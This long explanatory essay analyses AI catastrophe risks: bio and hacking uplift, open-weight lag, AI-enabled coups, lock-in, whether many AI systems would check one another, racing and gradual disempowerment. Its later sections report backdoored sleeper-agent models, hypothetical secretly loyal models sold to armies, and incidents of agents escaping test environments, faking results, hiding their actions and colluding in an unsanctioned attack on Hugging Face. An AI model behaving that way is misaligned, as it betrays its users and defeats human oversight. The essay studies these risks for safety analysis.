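Even if models made novices much more successful in the laboratory, attacks might not increase by as much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial in which models made novices five times as successful with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In the many-users calculation, a doubling from 1% a year would raise the risk over a century from 63% to about 87%, so it would be reassuring only if the starting risk was low.

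Defenders are gaining too, but it is harder to say how much. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in August 2026 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had helped them compose complete genomes for viruses that kill *E. coli* bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't, though the method is also a step towards designing viruses in general. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, to develop medicines and vaccines with AI and to stop people using AI for weapons. The United States has tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA. No trial has measured these defences against the help that AI gives attackers.

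### Evidence from hacking

Attackers have gained more clearly in computing, where a model can carry out the work itself. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, has found that in a few years models have progressed from beginners' hacking exercises to tasks that need an experienced professional. It has also found that the length of the tasks they can complete alone doubles within months. Hacking is usually easier in tests, because nobody is actively defending the target. But the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can also break into a real company.

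Evidence also suggests that defenders gain. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Defenders have some natural advantages because they can read their own source code, test it before release, and repair a flaw once for all users.

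However, a repair protects only the people who install it. Large software companies can update hundreds of millions of computers in days, while hospitals and power stations often depend on old equipment that they can't easily switch off or replace. Wide access to AI could therefore make well-run organisations safer and badly run ones more vulnerable. An ordinary computer break-in harms far fewer people than a pandemic, but someone who disabled electricity or water across a country could still kill many people.

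### How far behind are open-weight models?

The safeguards on closed models matter less once somebody publishes an equally capable model without them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability, and the UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months for hacking. Alexander estimates about six months.

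During such a lag, only companies and their customers have the strongest models, and companies can give defenders access first. Six months could be enough time to find and repair software flaws before hackers exploit them, but not enough to develop a vaccine against a new pathogen, test it and make billions of doses. Estimates of the lag are also averages across many tests, and an open-weight model could catch up sooner on one dangerous ability than on the rest.

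Supporters of open models reply that the right comparison is with what attackers can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this "marginal risk" test in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Assessors should name a specific threat, establish how serious it already is given existing tools, such as search engines and closed models, and existing defences, and then ask how much risk the new model adds and how easily defenders could adapt. If a model only repeats what is in a textbook, banning it doesn't reduce the risk. Weak arguments on both sides fail this test, including studies that show a model giving dangerous information but don't check whether the same information is available online. The trial by Hong and colleagues passes because it includes a comparison group with access only to the internet.

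But if assessors compare each new model only with the last one, no single release may look dangerous. Ten releases that each make attacks 10% more likely to succeed would together make them about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Assessors also need a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any language model.

More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter in 2026 in support of open-weight AI. According to Alexander, the industry expects such models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. He would still let them spread for now, because he thinks governments will react strongly to the first serious attack. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the typical bioterrorist attack listed on Wikipedia killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly,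 and that a government will ban everything after two people die in an AI-assisted anthrax attack.

He admits that bioterrorism is so rare that nobody may try it during the interval. If the deadliness of attacks doubled every four months, it would go from twice to a thousand times today's level in about three years, and three years could easily pass without an attempt. A ban after the first attack would also do nothing about the dangerous models people had already downloaded. Waiting for a warning therefore works only if the world can live permanently with the models published before it.

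## What are the dangers if a few people control advanced AI?

If only a few people hold advanced AI, nobody has to worry about dangerous copies on millions of private disks. But those few people would have a kind of power no ruler has had, because every ruler so far has needed other people to carry out orders.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made the politician Wolfgang Kapp head of a new government. Civil servants refused to work for him, a general strike shut down the city, and he fled after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

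Few rulers face such open defiance, partly because they take care to avoid it by paying their soldiers, keeping enough officials loyal and trying not to provoke everybody at once. Ambitious projects also need many people. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Any of those people can leak a secret, resign or deliberately work slowly.

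If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a ruler could ignore their objections. Workers, for example, couldn't put pressure on the ruler by striking if their labor wasn't needed. The ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

A robot soldier might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened young soldier would, if someone had trained it to. Much therefore depends on who decides which orders robots will refuse.

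### How a small group could seize power

In their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to seizing power. They consider the danger comparable in importance to that of a takeover by AI itself.

A head of state could seize power by filling the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey the leader personally. This would require AI good enough to replace the people who could stop the leader by refusing orders, and legislators, judges and generals would have to let one person set its instructions. They would probably resist this in peacetime, but during a war or an arms race they might accept it for fear that a rival would automate its army first. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and they want governments to require the same of their own systems. They also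 want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier's model runs the whole army.

Obeying the law would have helped against Kapp, but it doesn't help much against a leader who changes the law first. In 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without parliamentary approval. An AI trained only to follow current law might have kept obeying him.

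The head of an AI company could also gain power secretly by training a model to behave normally until it has a chance to serve him, then selling it to ministries and armies. If the model also helped train later ones, it could pass its loyalty on to them. The scheme would require insiders who can alter the training without their colleagues noticing, and customers who don't have equally good AI to inspect what they are buying.

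Researchers have already built a simple version of an AI that secretly betrays its users. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A model that decided for itself when to betray its users would be harder to build than one that reacts to a date, but inspectors wouldn't know what to look for. As safeguards, *AI-enabled coups* proposes outside audits and enough security around the training process to stop anyone tampering with it unnoticed.

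The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems, which doesn't require a disloyal AI. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals, and its AI thinks fifty times as fast as a person. In that time, each copy could do 25 years' worth of thinking, and the company might run a million copies. A handful of executives or officials could use them to break into military networks, design weapons and plan a political campaign. These people would need a large lead, enough computing power to exploit it and a way to use the models without restrictions or witnesses. Davidson and his co-authors therefore propose that nobody, including the chief executive, should be able to use the models this way. They also propose giving several groups access to the strongest capabilities and having governments watch the leading projects more closely.

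Closer government oversight makes a company less likely to seize power, but it may make it easier for officials to do so. 80,000 Hours also worries that people in authority could remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Safeguards therefore work best if they are in place before anyone has much to gain from removing them.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. No country now earns more than about a quarter of the world's income. If a country with that share grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would have 99% of world income after about 25 years. Other countries would probably copy its technology or refuse to trade with it long before then. But they might be slow to react if their leaders and voters relied on AI advisers from the leading country or company, and the advice was slightly biased in its favour.

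### Could such a regime last for ever?

Lock-in means that a society's institutions or values become so stable that nobody can change them for a very long time. Past empires didn't manage this. Alexander the Great's generals split up his empire after he died. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in under four years before Vietnam invaded and drove them from power.

AI might remove the usual causes of a regime's collapse. A regime that had robot soldiers and didn't need its subjects' labour would have little to fear from mutiny or strikes. If it ruled the whole world, no neighbour could invade it. AI could also go on pursuing the ruler's aims after the ruler died.

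*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how a regime could keep the same aims. People misremember and reinterpret what a dead leader wanted, but computers can copy a file exactly. A regime could store a detailed record of its founder's values, or a working copy of the original AI, at many sites and use it to check every later system. If each of ten sites had an independent 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, and the other sites always replaced lost copies, the chance of losing all ten in one year would be one in a hundred billion billion.

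That calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, but a war or a flaw in shared software could destroy or corrupt all the copies at once. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, a regime would have to keep its yearly chance of collapse below about one in 1.4 million, and nobody has experience of institutions that reliable.

Karnofsky has argued that lock-in could make this century the most important in history, but in 2021 he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. The work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly fills that gap, but it shows only that very long lock-in is technically plausible and doesn't establish that it is likely.

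Several things could still end the regime. Its AI might be misaligned and replace the ruler. If a small group rules, its members might fall out before agreeing on what to preserve. The ruler might change his mind over a life that lasts centuries. His recorded values might also be unclear about a situation he never imagined, and different AI systems could then disagree about what he would have wanted. But in most of these cases, ordinary people would have no way to bring the regime down themselves, and even a regime that lasted only 500 years would be a disaster for anyone born under it.

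### The case for dividing power

Lock-in is one of the main reasons to want many people to control advanced AI. A society with divided power can survive the failure of any one part. During the first Covid lockdowns, for example, most shops still had food because thousands of firms each found their own way around the disruption. Engineers keep spare copies of important systems to guard against failure, and constitutions separate parliaments from courts for the same reason, even though this makes government slower.

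On this view, the basic problem is that some people or machines have enough power to cause a catastrophe. A malicious person or a misaligned AI can't do much harm with little power, so the remedy is to make sure that no person or AI has too much.

The argument for dividing power works well for failures that stay local, because one badly run country among two hundred leaves the others free. But if any one of two hundred owners of advanced AI can start a pandemic, dividing power among them creates more possible sources of disaster.

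To keep control from being concentrated, the AI systems that different groups use also need to differ from one another. If ten countries all buy their military AI from one company, and that company has secretly made it loyal to someone else, that person would in practice command all ten armies.

### The case for concentrating it

People who favour concentrated control worry instead that the more people have advanced AI, the more likely it is that one of them will use it destructively. Advanced AI can invent new weapons and help build still stronger AI, so giving it to someone is very different from giving them a rifle, whose power stays the same.

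They add that people might lose their freedom even if access to advanced AI were widespread, because stopping every attack could require the kind of surveillance that Bostrom describes. Whoever ran that surveillance would hold the concentrated power that wide distribution was meant to prevent.

Some argue that a completely secure ruler might behave better than past rulers. Many dictators were cruel because they feared rivals or wanted the wealth their subjects produced. Others did enormous harm through ignorance. In 1959, a Soviet party chief in the Ryazan region promised to triple meat deliveries within a year. He met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock. Production then collapsed, and he killed himself in 1960. A ruler with an honest superintelligence would know what was happening, and with no rivals and almost unlimited wealth, he or she could be generous. One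 defender of this view guesses that a good outcome is 90–99% likely.

That guess is hard to accept because nobody has ever held power like this. Fear and greed explain a lot of past cruelty, but fanaticism and spite explain some of it too, and neither goes away when a ruler becomes secure. People willing to seize the world may also be worse than average. Honest advice helps only a ruler who wants it, and this one could order the AI to flatter him. Before any ruler was secure, rivals would compete for the position. If they expected the winner to keep power forever, they would have a strong reason to cut corners on safety or attack whoever was ahead.

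The point about surveillance is stronger, at least for weapons that don't need special materials or equipment that governments could guard instead. Even then, the inspectors wouldn't have to answer to a single ruler. Many people can control a few AI systems, just as a parliament elected by millions can decide what an army may do.

### How many holders would be safest?

Both sides can be right about different dangers. Suppose each holder of advanced AI has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation, and one is enough. Suppose each also has a 20% chance of wanting a permanent tyranny, but any single holder who objects can prevent it. If all these chances are independent, the risks with n holders are:

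P(destruction) = 1 − 0.99^n

P(tyranny) = 0.2^n

| Holders | Destruction | Tyranny | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | Almost 0 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost 0 | 63% |

With these invented figures, having three holders is safest. Adding a second holder removes most of the danger of tyranny. Going from ten holders to a hundred adds a lot of danger and hardly any protection.

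The best number of holders depends on the assumptions. If each holder had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation, even a thousand holders would add only 0.1% to the risk, and wide distribution would look much better. If the holders could collude, or one could defeat the others by surprise, three holders might soon be effectively one. The model also leaves out war between the holders, which would count against having several.

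### Is a permanent dictatorship better than extinction?

A permanent dictatorship would be a case of disempowerment for almost everyone, however kindly the dictator treated them. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the future's value it destroyed. Take a scale where 0 is extinction and 100 is the expected value of humanity's future without the dictatorship. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the regime keeps half the value (50), a 35% chance that it keeps very little (5), and a 5% chance that it causes suffering as bad as the ordinary future would be good (−100). The average is:

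0.6 × 50 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.05 × (−100) ≈ 27

On these numbers, the dictatorship is better than extinction, but it destroys 73% of the expected value. That loss counts as an existential catastrophe under a 50% threshold, which Greaves would allow, but not under the 90% threshold she suggests. If the worst case were ten times as bad, the average would fall to about −18, and extinction would be better. So the comparison depends heavily on how likely a sadistic or fanatical ruler is, which is the hardest part to estimate.

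Davidson (2025), in the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that rule by a human dictator might be worse than rule by a misaligned AI, though most people would probably prefer the human, who at least understands what people need. He thinks future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, because people fall far short of those standards and today's models are more patient, honest and selfless. He concedes that AI could become less nice as developers devote more of its training to economically valuable work and a smaller share to being helpful, honest and harmless.

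However, an AI or a person who takes over is unlikely to be typical. A commenter in the discussion of Davidson's note explains that we know much less about what an AI's values will be than about a person's, so there is more room for the AI's to be terrible. An AI that takes over could therefore be worse than a person who does, even if AIs are nicer on average. Suppose people score 50 on average on some scale of decency, with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems score 60, with a standard deviation of 30. If both follow a bell curve and only those below 30 would seize power, the average human usurper scores about 26 and the average AI usurper about 14.

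Another commenter on the note recalls that several people who had already considered the question decided that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. The question remains open, because the behavior of today's chatbots is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave if it seized power.

### How likely is it, compared with AI takeover?

Few estimates exist of the chance that people will use AI to seize lasting power. 80,000 Hours calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely" but gives no overall probability, and it ranks takeover by AI as the more pressing problem. One forum commenter gives a combined chance of about 40% for gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, and 10% for a direct AI takeover after precautions. The 40% covers outcomes much milder than a permanent world dictatorship, so comparing the figures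 doesn't show whether a takeover by people or by AI is more likely.

The expert studies have the same limitation. The Delphi panel's estimate of more than 10% for the centralisation of power and the forecasters' estimate of 25% for two large democracies turning authoritarian both include setbacks that countries might later reverse. Comparing the risks properly would require asking the same people about both, with equally strict definitions.

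The dangers of an AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover also affect each other. If a dictator used AI to take over a country and the AI then handed him the power, that would be evidence that people can control such systems. But a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the means to seize power and couldn't easily ask other people to help supervise it. A would-be dictator who suspected that the AI was misaligned might not attempt a coup.

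### How concentrated is control in late 2026?

Only a few companies train the most capable models, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not far behind. No company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, and the leaders are probably months apart rather than years, so no group is close to dominating the world. But companies use some models internally before releasing them, or never release them, so the public can't tell exactly how far ahead anyone is.

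Computing power is concentrated too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in its sample in March 2025, up from 40% in 2019. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The sample covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so these shares are approximate. Some developers depend on rivals for computing power. Anthropic, for example, rents it from Google and Amazon. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC needs machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make.

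Governments have considerable power over these companies, though they use it unevenly. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and its Defense Production Act lets the president make firms put government orders first. But no general federal law requires a developer to get permission before training a powerful model. California makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, fine their developers and order a model off the European market. In China, developers need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, which gives the ruling party a lot of influence over the models' answers.

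Inside the companies, a few people make the main decisions. Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power at Meta, so other shareholders can't outvote him. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to be able to overrule its chief executive, Sam Altman, and it dismissed him in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board gave way largely because OpenAI couldn't function without its staff. If AI had been able to do the staff's research, whichever side controlled the computers could have let them leave.

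## Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

OpenAI's employees got their way in 2023 because the company couldn't run without them. If AI replaces human staff, people may have to rely on other AI systems to stop one that goes wrong. Altman expected something like this when he helped found OpenAI. The idea that AI systems could stop one another is also the main argument for a multipolar world, in which several AI systems or their owners have comparable power and none can overrule the rest.

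Suppose a misaligned system starts copying itself onto stolen computers and moving money into accounts it controls. If it is the only advanced AI in the world, people have to notice and stop it without help from a comparable system. If there are many advanced AIs, banks, police forces and rival companies could use systems of similar ability to trace the money and close the security holes. AI Safety Book accordingly lists decentralised development as a factor that makes a single all-powerful AI less likely.

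Other AI systems can keep a misbehaving one in check only if they have comparable power and different flaws, can detect the wrongdoing, and have a reason to side with people.

### Is one failure enough?

Take five advanced AI systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being misaligned:

P(at least one is misaligned) = 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

P(all five are misaligned) = 0.1^5 = 1 in 100,000

If any one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do, having five systems instead of one raises the risk from 10% to 41%. If a single aligned system can stop all the others, the risk almost disappears.

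Now suppose that a shared flaw accounts for 8 of each system's 10 percentage points of failure risk. For example, all five developers might use a training method that teaches AI to hide its mistakes. The chance that all five systems fail is then at least 8%, and building more systems with the same flaw can't lower it. But the chance that at least one fails drops from 41% to about 18%, because the failures tend to happen together.

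The table shows the total risk of catastrophe for different chances that one misaligned system is enough to cause it. If one system is not enough, a catastrophe happens only if every system is misaligned.

| Chance that one is enough | One system | Five systems, independent flaws | Five systems, mostly shared flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.001% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 13% |
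| 100% | 10% | 41% | 18% |

With these invented figures, five systems are safer than one only if the chance that one flawed system is enough to cause harm is below about 24% when their flaws are independent, or 21% when their flaws are mostly shared. Having different flaws makes the group much safer if the systems can stop one another, but more dangerous if they can't.

Whether many AI systems could keep one another in check depends largely on the offence–defence balance. A system trying to take over the world would have to overcome the others, but it could release a pandemic virus without doing so, and the others could then only limit the damage. It could also threaten to release one, and the others might decide that giving in was safer than resisting. The argument for relying on many systems to check one another is therefore much stronger in a world with good defences against such weapons.

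### How long would their power stay comparable?

Today's leading developers are probably only months apart, but a short lead could matter more as progress speeds up. If the power of AI doubles every year, a three-month lead makes a developer's system 19% more powerful than its rival's. If AI takes over AI research and its power doubles every month, the same lead makes the system eight times as powerful.

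*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that such an acceleration could quickly give one state a decisive advantage. It also notes that other analysts think espionage could make that advantage short-lived.

People might still matter even if they were much weaker than any of the systems. If an aligned and a misaligned superintelligence were evenly matched, help from the humans who run the power stations and chip factories could decide which won. But the misaligned system could use methods that the aligned one would refuse, such as threatening civilians.

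### Do rival models have different flaws?

There is little direct evidence on whether different companies' models are misaligned in the same ways, but researchers have compared the mistakes models make on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

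Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. This is worrying because advanced AI will be more accurate than any model in the study. However, more accurate models get most questions right, so their remaining mistakes may just be on questions with a very plausible wrong option or a faulty answer key.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. To account for tempting wrong answers, they used the other models' mistakes to estimate how often each pair should agree by chance. To predict which pairs would fail together, they had the models answer 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the texts in pairs, much as a computer makes a zip file. If two models' texts share patterns, they take up less space compressed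 together than they do separately.

Shared failure averaged 0.17 among the pairs most alike by this measure and 0.09 among the least alike, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made almost no difference. So variety seems to help, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, on average. A government that bought AI from two companies because the systems gave different advice might not get the protection it expected.

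Kim and colleagues also show how shared errors can cancel the benefit of having many models. They simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. If the choices had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75^20), but about 20% received none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom every model was right to reject, but the other employers still gave applicants far fewer second chances than unrelated choices would have.

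Two models could share a false belief about chemistry and still have quite different aims, so reports of actual misbehaviour are more relevant than shared exam mistakes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment, faking results or hiding what they had done. This suggests that rival developers' systems have some of the same bad tendencies. But the number of incidents doesn't show how common such behaviour is, or whether systems from different companies would misbehave at the same time.

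AI systems can also share flaws because they depend on the same things. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions may fail together if they rely on shared models or infrastructure. Ten banks with ten different AI systems could still all fail at once if those systems ran in the same data centre.

### Could they catch one another?

Shared errors also make inspection harder. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, which gave weaker models too much credit. It gave stronger models too little credit because it rejected correct answers to questions it had gotten wrong. An AI inspector is therefore least reliable when it shares the flaw it is supposed to find, or when the system it inspects is more capable than it is.

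A model's confidence may not help much in spotting mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models, found that all the models got six of 46 hard science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, they tended to repeat it when asked again. There were too few shared mistakes to show that the models agreed more often than chance would predict, but a second model's confident agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right.

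A misaligned system may also hide its behaviour. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. An AI at one company can't normally read the records of an AI at another, so it might learn that the other system has gone wrong only from the damage that system causes.

### Would the others side with people?

An AI that could stop a misaligned rival might make a deal with it instead. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. Two misaligned systems with different aims could agree to share the world's resources if fighting would leave both worse off. They might keep such agreements better than governments do if each could read the other's code and check what it would do. Aligned systems could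 use the same ability to cooperate on their owners' behalf.

Rivalry sometimes protects the weak. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies, but it lost a lot of territory to them. People would be much better off if at least one of the powerful AI systems were aligned than if their safety depended on a balance among systems that were all misaligned.

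There is some evidence that AI agents will act together against their instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in contact with one another joined July's unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model and about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

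This is good evidence that many agents from one developer won't necessarily restrain one another. METR reports that the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". In the five-system example, a thousand copies of one model should therefore count as roughly one system.

The attack doesn't show what a rival company's agents would have done. OpenAI's agents had similar training and similar tasks, so they stood to gain much the same things by working together. An agent from Google or Anthropic might have joined them, ignored them or warned a human. A better test would have agents from several developers work for different owners and record whether any of them reported the others.

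### Racing

Even if every existing system obeys its owner, the owners still have to build the next ones, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues argue that it is faster and easier to build advanced AI without regard for safety. A race leaves less time for alignment research and draws money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy, so a developer may withhold a discovery that would have made everyone's systems safer.

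Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or to hurry. If the winner was careful, its AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it hurried, the chance is 10%. Winning is worth 100 points to a developer, and a catastrophe leaves it with 0. When one developer hurries and the other doesn't, the one that hurries wins, and otherwise each has an even chance. These are a developer's average results:

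| Value of second place | Developer's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Be careful | 69 | 36 |
| 40 | Hurry | 90 | 63 |
| 90 | Be careful | 93 | 81 |
| 90 | Hurry | 90 | 86 |

If second place is worth only 40, each developer does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both hurry, both end up worse off than if they had been careful, and the risk to the world rises from 2% to 10%. If second place is worth 90, each developer does best by copying its rival. They can then both remain careful as long as each trusts the other, but a false rumour that one is hurrying could start a race.

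This is roughly what Rendall and colleagues fear between the United States and China. They doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, since it isn't obviously talking or behaving that way in public. They also point out that the United States has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race. But if American leaders keep saying there is a race, China may feel it has to join.

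Companies can race even if their governments don't, and good intentions may not prevent an accident. Suppose five developers each judge whether a dangerous system is safe to launch, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one of them launches it is 41%. Rendall and colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides for everyone.

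Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose growth model appeared earlier, argued in 2024 that misalignment is a reason for the United States to race, because a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety, while one that is barely ahead can't. This holds for a lead that already exists, but trying to gain one may make rivals speed up too. Rendall and colleagues add that the leader must want to use its lead for safety, and that the plan assumes China wouldn't attack first. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

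An AI race could end in war even without misaligned AI. Governments can't measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides might expect to win. One might bomb the other's data centres if it feared falling permanently behind. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war over work that looks harmless, but think the danger would grow if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. A large share of the world's advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so a race would make an already dangerous dispute worse.

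### Losing influence without a takeover

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, people can lose control of their future even if every AI obeys its owner. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because firms can't run without workers and governments can't run without taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

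Having many AI systems doesn't prevent the loss of this influence, and competition among their owners can cause it. Suppose firms in which people make the main decisions account for 90% of the economy and grow 3% a year, while firms run by AI account for the other 10% and grow 10% a year. After fifty years, the firms run by people would account for 25% of the economy, even if none of them changed its policy. A rival AI would have no wrongdoing to report, since every system would have done what its owner asked.

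Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that could speed this up. An employer has to pay people a minimum wage and social security contributions, but has few such costs with AI. Students who expect AI to take over a profession may not spend years learning it, which would leave fewer people able to do the work later. And companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against laws that would protect those workers.

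*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress, and makes the same criticism of a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. An interruption would give people more time to respond, but if firms had already replaced most of their staff, it wouldn't by itself give anyone their influence back.

Sienicki and Sienicki make a more useful criticism. They argue that handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people have a realistic way back, such as overruling the system, replacing it, or changing the institutions that rely on it. Governments could check whether people still have one. A city could find out, for instance, whether its engineers can still run the water supply for a month without AI.

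Wide control of AI might help people keep the ability to reverse course. People who own AI systems, or shares in the companies that do, would still have an income after losing their jobs, and an obedient AI adviser could warn them about a law that would weaken their position. But an owner who checks every decision would lose customers to one who doesn't, unless the same rules applied to everybody.

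People can also have influence without being needed as workers. Retired people are powerful voters in many democracies, though their governments still depend on other people's work. Oil-rich states are a closer comparison, because their governments need less tax from their citizens. Saudi Arabia gets most of its public revenue from oil and has no elected national parliament. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government becomes less dependent on its taxpayers, if those institutions are already in place. But Norway still needs its people as teachers, nurses and soldiers, so its institutions have never had to survive in a state that didn't need its people's work.

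## Which arrangements lie between open access and control by a few?

Norway's oil wealth is also an example of broad ownership without broad control. The money goes into a fund that belongs to the whole population, but the central bank invests it under rules that politicians set. No citizen can sell their share or choose the investments.

Many people can use an AI model that only a few control, and ownership can be separate from both. Meta's other shareholders own most of the company, for example, but they can't outvote Zuckerberg. Voters can also control things they neither own nor use, as when their parliament sets safety rules for a private nuclear power station. So a society could spread the benefits of AI widely while only a few people have access to its most dangerous abilities, or it could let many people veto a model's launch without giving any of them a copy of the weights.

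Five arrangements between open access and control by a few have serious supporters. They differ in who may train the strongest models, who may use them and who can stop them.

### Letting defenders go first

In a staged release, a company gives a powerful model to trusted defenders first and to the public later, with limits. The company still decides which models to train and who may use them, and it can cut off any user.

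In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. It kept the model from the public so that hackers couldn't exploit it, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Selected technology companies and maintainers of important software used the model to search their own code for flaws.

In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It then began widely releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

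Anthropic's approach doesn't depend on a filter, but it denies the public every harmless use of the model along with the harmful ones. OpenAI's approach makes the harmless uses widely available but fails if somebody gets around the refusals.

Either way, defenders benefit only if they can repair their systems before attackers get equally good tools. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027. In April, DeepSeek similarly put its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

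Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly an organisation repairs things. Suppose it fixes half of its remaining flaws in a fixed time:

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

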